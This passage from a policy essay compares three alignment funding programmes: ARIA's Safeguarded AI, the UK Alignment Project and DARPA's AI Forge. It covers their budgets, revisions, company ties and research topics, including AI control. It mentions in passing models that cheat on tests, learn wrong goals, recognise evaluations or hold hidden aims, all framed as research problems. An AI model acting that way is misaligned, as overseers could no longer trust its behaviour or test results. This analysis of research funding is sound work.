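That is a reason to change the tests often rather than drop them. A funder could pay one group to invent new kinds of hidden behaviour and another to detect them, and reward the first group when the second fails. It could also reserve part of the budget for researchers who don't enter the competition. TrojAI's evaluators filled that role almost by accident, but a programme on alignment could plan for it from the start.

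## British and American alignment funding since 2024

Since 2024, Britain and the United States have started three programmes that deal with alignment more directly than TrojAI did. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which follows the ARPA model, runs Safeguarded AI. The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, runs the Alignment Project, and DARPA and the NSF jointly run AI Forge. It is too early to judge any of these programmes by its effect on AI systems. But the agencies have already had to decide how to define the problem, whom to fund and how closely to work with AI companies, and all of them have changed their plans at least once.

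### Safeguarded AI's original plan

Safeguarded AI has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Its first director, the software engineer David Dalrymple, wanted to show that advanced AI could manage things like power grids and clinical trials with mathematical guarantees of safety. Nora Ammann explains in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the original plan also had a political aim. ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's proposals before they take effect.

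A gatekeeper needs a mathematical model of whatever the AI is managing, a specification of what is acceptable, and a certificate, meaning evidence that a proposal meets the specification. One of Ammann's examples is a specification that limits the harm an AI system may add compared with doing nothing:

P(harm if the AI acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ *ε*

The comparison matters because a power grid can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. If the chance of a blackout this week is already 0.1% and *ε* is 0.01 percentage points, the gatekeeper would block any plan that raised the chance above 0.11%.

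A certificate can be very hard to find but much easier to check. One kind, called a supermartingale, is a danger score *V* for every possible state *x* of the system. The score is never negative, is at least 1 in every harmful state, and on average does not rise from one step to the next:

E[*V*(*x*ₜ₊₁) | *x*ₜ] ≤ *V*(*x*ₜ)

It follows that

P(the system ever reaches a harmful state) ≤ *V*(*x*₀)

where *x*₀ is the starting state. A grid that starts with a score of 0.001 therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching a harmful state. If the chance were 1 in 100, the harmful cases alone would push the average score up to at least 0.01, which the rule forbids. An AI system can look for *V* by training a neural network, and a small program that people trust can then check the conditions. Nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

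As with HACMS, the guarantee depends on its assumptions. If the engineers left out the way ice brings down power lines, the proof does not rule out blackouts caused by ice. The plan avoided the difficulty of specifying good behaviour for a general-purpose AI by restricting AI to jobs where people can define a bad outcome, such as a blackout.

ARIA divided the work into three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. One non-profit would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use the tools. Other teams would apply the results to problems such as balancing energy supply.

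### Two cancelled parts and a new thesis

ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought companies would soon develop many of the abilities the programme needed, whether or not ARIA paid for them. When he told colleagues that he would probably reject all the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

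ARIA moved about 30% of the programme's budget to the tools. In early 2026 it also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems, although first-round teams could finish their projects. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper does little to restrain people who can get an equally dangerous model through an ordinary chat service.

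Dalrymple then became an adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director. ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS at DARPA.

The revised programme resembles HACMS more than the original did. Ammann argues that AI agents can now write software much faster than people can check it. She cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program, which would have taken people an estimated two to 17 weeks. If agents could also write proofs at that speed, verification might become practical for programs much larger than seL4.

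Existing proof tools were designed for people, so ARIA is paying for new ones that many agents can use at once. One idea is a database that accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof, and records failed attempts as well as successful ones. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which became the basis of most business databases.

The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites teams to build security software in eight-week cycles, with a separate team of attackers testing each system. As of early December 2026, ARIA had not announced the winners of its previous cybersecurity call, which closed in July.

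ARIA's most prominently featured result comes from the older plan. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of what they do, and identified promising uses for AI. This is useful groundwork, but the project has not yet tested whether an AI system with a guarantee is safer than one without. The cancelled second round would have been the obvious way to fund such a test. ARIA said it might extend a few of the best projects.

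### Whether ARIA was flexible or chose a bad goal

Cancelling the £18 million award looks like good management. Dalrymple was making a judgement about additionality, and most public funders could not have acted on it so quickly. Up to five teams lost the chance to win the award after spending three and a half months on full proposals, though ARIA had paid them for that time.

The political goal was weaker from the beginning. A £59 million research programme had little influence over whether companies released powerful models, and a successful demonstration on a power grid in 2027 would have come after many of those decisions. Leading companies were already selling public access to their best models when ARIA published the original thesis in early 2024. Those models were much less dangerous than today's, and it was reasonable to think governments might restrict stronger ones. But ARIA could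 have said that it would end the gatekeeper plan if this assumption proved wrong, and set a date for checking it.

The new goal is more realistic but further from alignment. Verified software can stop hackers, including AI ones, and help contain a model, but it does not make the model's aims match anyone's intentions. Ammann lists whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030 as an open question, so the programme now depends partly on other people's alignment research. A proof checker reduces that dependence because it rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it. It would not detect a subtly harmful specification proposed by an agent, so part of the programme aims to help people review specifications.

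ARIA's tools may also make AI more capable. Dalrymple hopes that companies will train models with them, because a model can sometimes pass a set of tests by cheating, whereas a proof must show that the code works in every case. Such training would probably make software safer, and it would also improve reasoning skills useful for many other purposes. As with RLHF, companies would have a commercial reason to adopt the method.

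Ammann defines success during the programme's lifetime as "credible proof points" and expects the most important uses to come after it ends. Almost any working demonstration could meet that standard. A stricter test would require AI agents to verify a program the size of seL4 with, say, a hundredth of the original labour, and the result to withstand the attackers. ARIA could announce a threshold like this before it sees the results.

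### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project spreads its money over many small projects. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute asks researchers to address either of two problems: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. It arranges more detailed questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental. It also welcomes proposals that fit none of these questions, and refers applicants to research lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit known for its work on AI control.

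In February 2026 the institute announced its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The grants totalled about £27 million and ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, with an average of £450,000. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, researchers can also get cloud computing, credits for using commercial models, and advice from the institute's alignment team. The average grant is far below Myers's estimate of the funding needed to redirect a typical biomedical scientist's research, so the grants are most likely to attract people whose work is already close to alignment.

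The programme's seven-member advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks; Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer; and Marcelo Mattar, who works on psychology and neuroscience. A mixed board may be less likely than a panel from a single field to reject an approach because it is unfamiliar.

It is less clear what happens when the grants run out. When it announced the first awards, the British government said a second round would open in summer 2026. The institute later closed applications and posted a notice that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The notice does not include a reason. Researchers who spent the spring preparing proposals lost some time, but the problem is more serious for people who have just moved into the field, because in Myers's data, winners of targeted grants stayed with the topic for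 only about as long as the funding lasted.

It is too early to judge the results, since most projects have had less than ten months. Papers published this early may describe work the researchers had already begun, as probably happened with some of the NSF's safety grants. A fairer test would be whether the 60 teams are more likely than applicants who narrowly missed out to still be working on alignment in 2029. The institute has the records for that comparison.

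### Company money in a public programme

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about 21% of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The other funders include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, and charities and public agencies from Britain, Canada and Australia. ARIA also funds the project, so adding the totals for the two British programmes could count some money twice.

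The companies' support helped the fund grow from the £15 million that Britain first announced. Giving through the fund may also be better for alignment research than making the same grants directly. A researcher who depends on a government institute has less reason to please OpenAI than one who depends on OpenAI directly, and the institute can fund work that none of the companies would have chosen.

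But the companies have a stake in the findings, because much of the research concerns their own models. A grant-holder who discovers a serious flaw in a contributor's model may worry about losing access to that model. An institute that wants the companies to contribute again may favor research on problems all developers share over research that embarrasses one of them. These pressures can exist without an explicit threat, and they would not be visible in a list of funded projects.

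Two members of the advisory board have ties to AI companies. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. People with this experience know which problems matter in practice, so the board would lose useful expertise by excluding them. The government announced the companies' contributions but did not say whether funders have any influence over which projects are chosen.

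The dependence is also one-sided. OpenAI's £5.6 million is roughly what 100 of its researchers would use in AI agents in six weeks, at the October median of $2,400 each per day. Withdrawing would save OpenAI very little, but the programme would lose a fifth of its money. The institute could protect itself by collecting contributions in advance, publishing a rule that funders cannot veto projects or papers, and reporting how many grants study the contributors' own models. A public programme should not have to rely on companies tolerating criticism, though they sometimes do, as Anthropic did with METR's review.

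### AI Forge and its 15 challenges

AI Forge carries out a recommendation in the 2025 AI Action Plan. DARPA's launch announcement of 1 June, *AI Forge* (2026), presents the programme as a way to combine universities' research skills with the models and computing power of leading AI companies. The programme began with a workshop in January 2026, where eight of those companies and officials from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies agreed on what the research should cover.

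DARPA's *AI Forge* report describes the resulting 15 challenges, five each on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. In interpretability, DARPA wants to identify the internal causes of a model's decisions well enough to predict what it will do. It also wants to trace failures that appear only after a long series of steps, and to evaluate scientific results from AI systems with more expertise than the people checking them. The control challenges involve keeping AI agents within limits that people set and ensuring that people can correct them. One aim of the robustness challenges is to make models withstand corrupted training data even if nobody can find the corruption, whereas TrojAI concentrated on finished models.

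DARPA argues that these problems need public money because they have no immediate commercial payoff. Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge, writes in *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026), "The market will not solve this organically". The claim is convincing for needs specific to the armed forces, such as preventing an agent from mixing data with different levels of classification. It is less convincing for interpretability, which companies already study and which is the largest topic in both counts of safety papers.

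Because the companies helped set the agenda, it is harder to judge how much public money supports research that would not have happened otherwise. The published list doesn't show whether they suggested problems they had no plans to work on, in which case public money would add a lot, or work they wanted done anyway and were happy for taxpayers to fund.

AI Forge projects are short and well funded. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more for up to one year. GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, says in *About AI Forge* that the first cycle capped projects at $1.5 million. That cap is more than five times what the NSF's 2023 call offered per year for a three-year award. It excludes cloud computing and model credits, which applicants request separately, so the cost of AI agents need not come out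 of the money for salaries.

Universities submit a five-page summary, and the best teams present at a "Pitch Day". A governing council led by DARPA, with the NSF as co-leader, then chooses the winners. Riverside Research, a non-profit, handles the contracts. Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, so other researchers and companies can use them freely.

Nearly 130 universities responded to the request for information, but there is still no public sign of an award. In late August 2026 the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. In late November the site's home page, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, listed new challenges for the second cycle but no winners from the first. DARPA may have chosen winners without announcing them. It also does not appear to have published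 a total budget.

DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months, and it has done so. The second list has nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth heading, AI assurance, for work on justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change. The control section now includes AI systems that do research themselves. Regular revision should help AI Forge keep up with new models better than TrojAI did. But DARPA will have revised the list twice before a 12-month project from the first cycle ends, so the project could fall behind unless its managers let the team change direction.

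### How far national security aims overlap with alignment

Military users and alignment researchers both want AI systems that do what people intend. DARPA's report discusses systems that are given the wrong goal, or that learn a goal in training that makes them behave wrongly in new situations. It also discusses tests that a capable agent might recognise as tests. These are central concerns of alignment research, and methods for dealing with them would be useful well beyond the armed forces.

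Unlike ARPA-E, the Defense Department can also buy what it funds. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a LessWrong post that shares Marge's letter to universities, describes the programme as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use. If the Pentagon refused to buy AI systems without certain safeguards, the companies that sell to it would have a strong reason to develop those safeguards. The slow adoption of HACMS's tools suggests that this would not happen quickly.

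The aims differ on whose intentions matter. A targeting system that follows its operator's orders exactly is reliable by military standards, but whether it makes other people safer depends on the orders. Commanders may also use AI more if it becomes more reliable. If better control halved the failure rate and the armed forces then used AI in four times as many operations, the number of failures would double.

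They can also diverge over how much risk to accept for better performance. One of the original challenges concerns systems that keep learning during use. DARPA holds that the military benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make this learning secure. A researcher mainly worried about models having hidden aims might prefer that nobody deploy such systems yet, because a model that keeps changing may no longer behave as it did in its safety tests. AI Forge will fund work on making these systems safer, but it is a poor place to argue against deploying them.

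National security rules also restrict who can do the research. Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead a project, and other foreign researchers need approval before the pitch stage. Only universities and military academies can apply, so independent alignment organisations would have to join as partners. Many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, and much alignment research happens outside universities. The Alignment Project, by contrast, gave its first grants to teams in eight countries.

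The change is especially noticeable at the NSF. Its 2023 safety call covered civilian systems such as robots that help older people at home, but the NSF emphasised national security in its launch statement for AI Forge. Interpretability tools developed for the military could still help civilian users, and the open-source requirement makes that more likely. Problems that matter only outside the military would need another funder.

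### Access, speed, independence and unfamiliar ideas

| | Safeguarded AI | Alignment Project | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to leading models | Less important, since the tools should work with any capable model | Model credits and cloud computing | Model credits and cloud computing, outside the project budget |
| Speed | Cancelled a major part within days of deciding to, but has yet to name recent winners | About seven months from launch to first awards | No known awards nearly six months after launch |
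| Independence from industry | High | Companies contribute money, and two of seven advisers have company ties | Companies helped to set the agenda and supply models |
| Room for unfamiliar ideas | One unusual approach, with little room for others | Wide | Limited to listed challenges, with one proposal per university |

Model credits normally let researchers send prompts to a model and read its answers. That is enough to study how the model fails, but not to find the internal causes of its decisions, as several of DARPA's interpretability challenges require. Unless the companies share their models' parameters, teams working on those challenges will have to use models whose parameters can be downloaded, and their results may not hold for the leading models. However, DARPA wrote one challenge for researchers who can see only a model's behaviour.

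AI Forge was slow to start but may be faster once it is running, because it has a regular cycle and a standing list of universities. The Alignment Project made its first awards quickly but then had no second round. A researcher deciding whether to change fields may care more about predictable funding calls than about the speed of a single call.

DARPA describes AI Forge projects as high-risk, but their one-year limit makes it harder to take risks. A team that has to show results after 12 months will probably choose something it already knows how to do. Myers and Tham's results for tenured professors also suggest that shorter grants discourage risk-taking.

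AI Forge's limit of one proposal per university could exclude good ideas before DARPA sees them. Administrators at a university with five strong groups have to choose one, and they may prefer an established laboratory to a junior researcher with a strange idea. If a university submits several proposals, AI Forge considers only the first that meets the rules. The limit makes the competition easier to manage and spreads opportunities among institutions, but some universities have more alignment expertise than others.

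How each agency chose its topics matters even more. AI Forge began from a consensus among eight companies and more than 15 government agencies, and a consensus that broad is unlikely to include an approach that only a few researchers believe in. Safeguarded AI committed tens of millions of pounds to one director's unusual vision, as an ARPA-style agency is supposed to do, but a single mistaken assumption can undo much of the plan. The Alignment Project is the best suited of the three to a field that disagrees about where to start, because it funded 60 teams with different methods and did not require them to accept its list of problems. However, it is the only one that has not announced when researchers can next apply.
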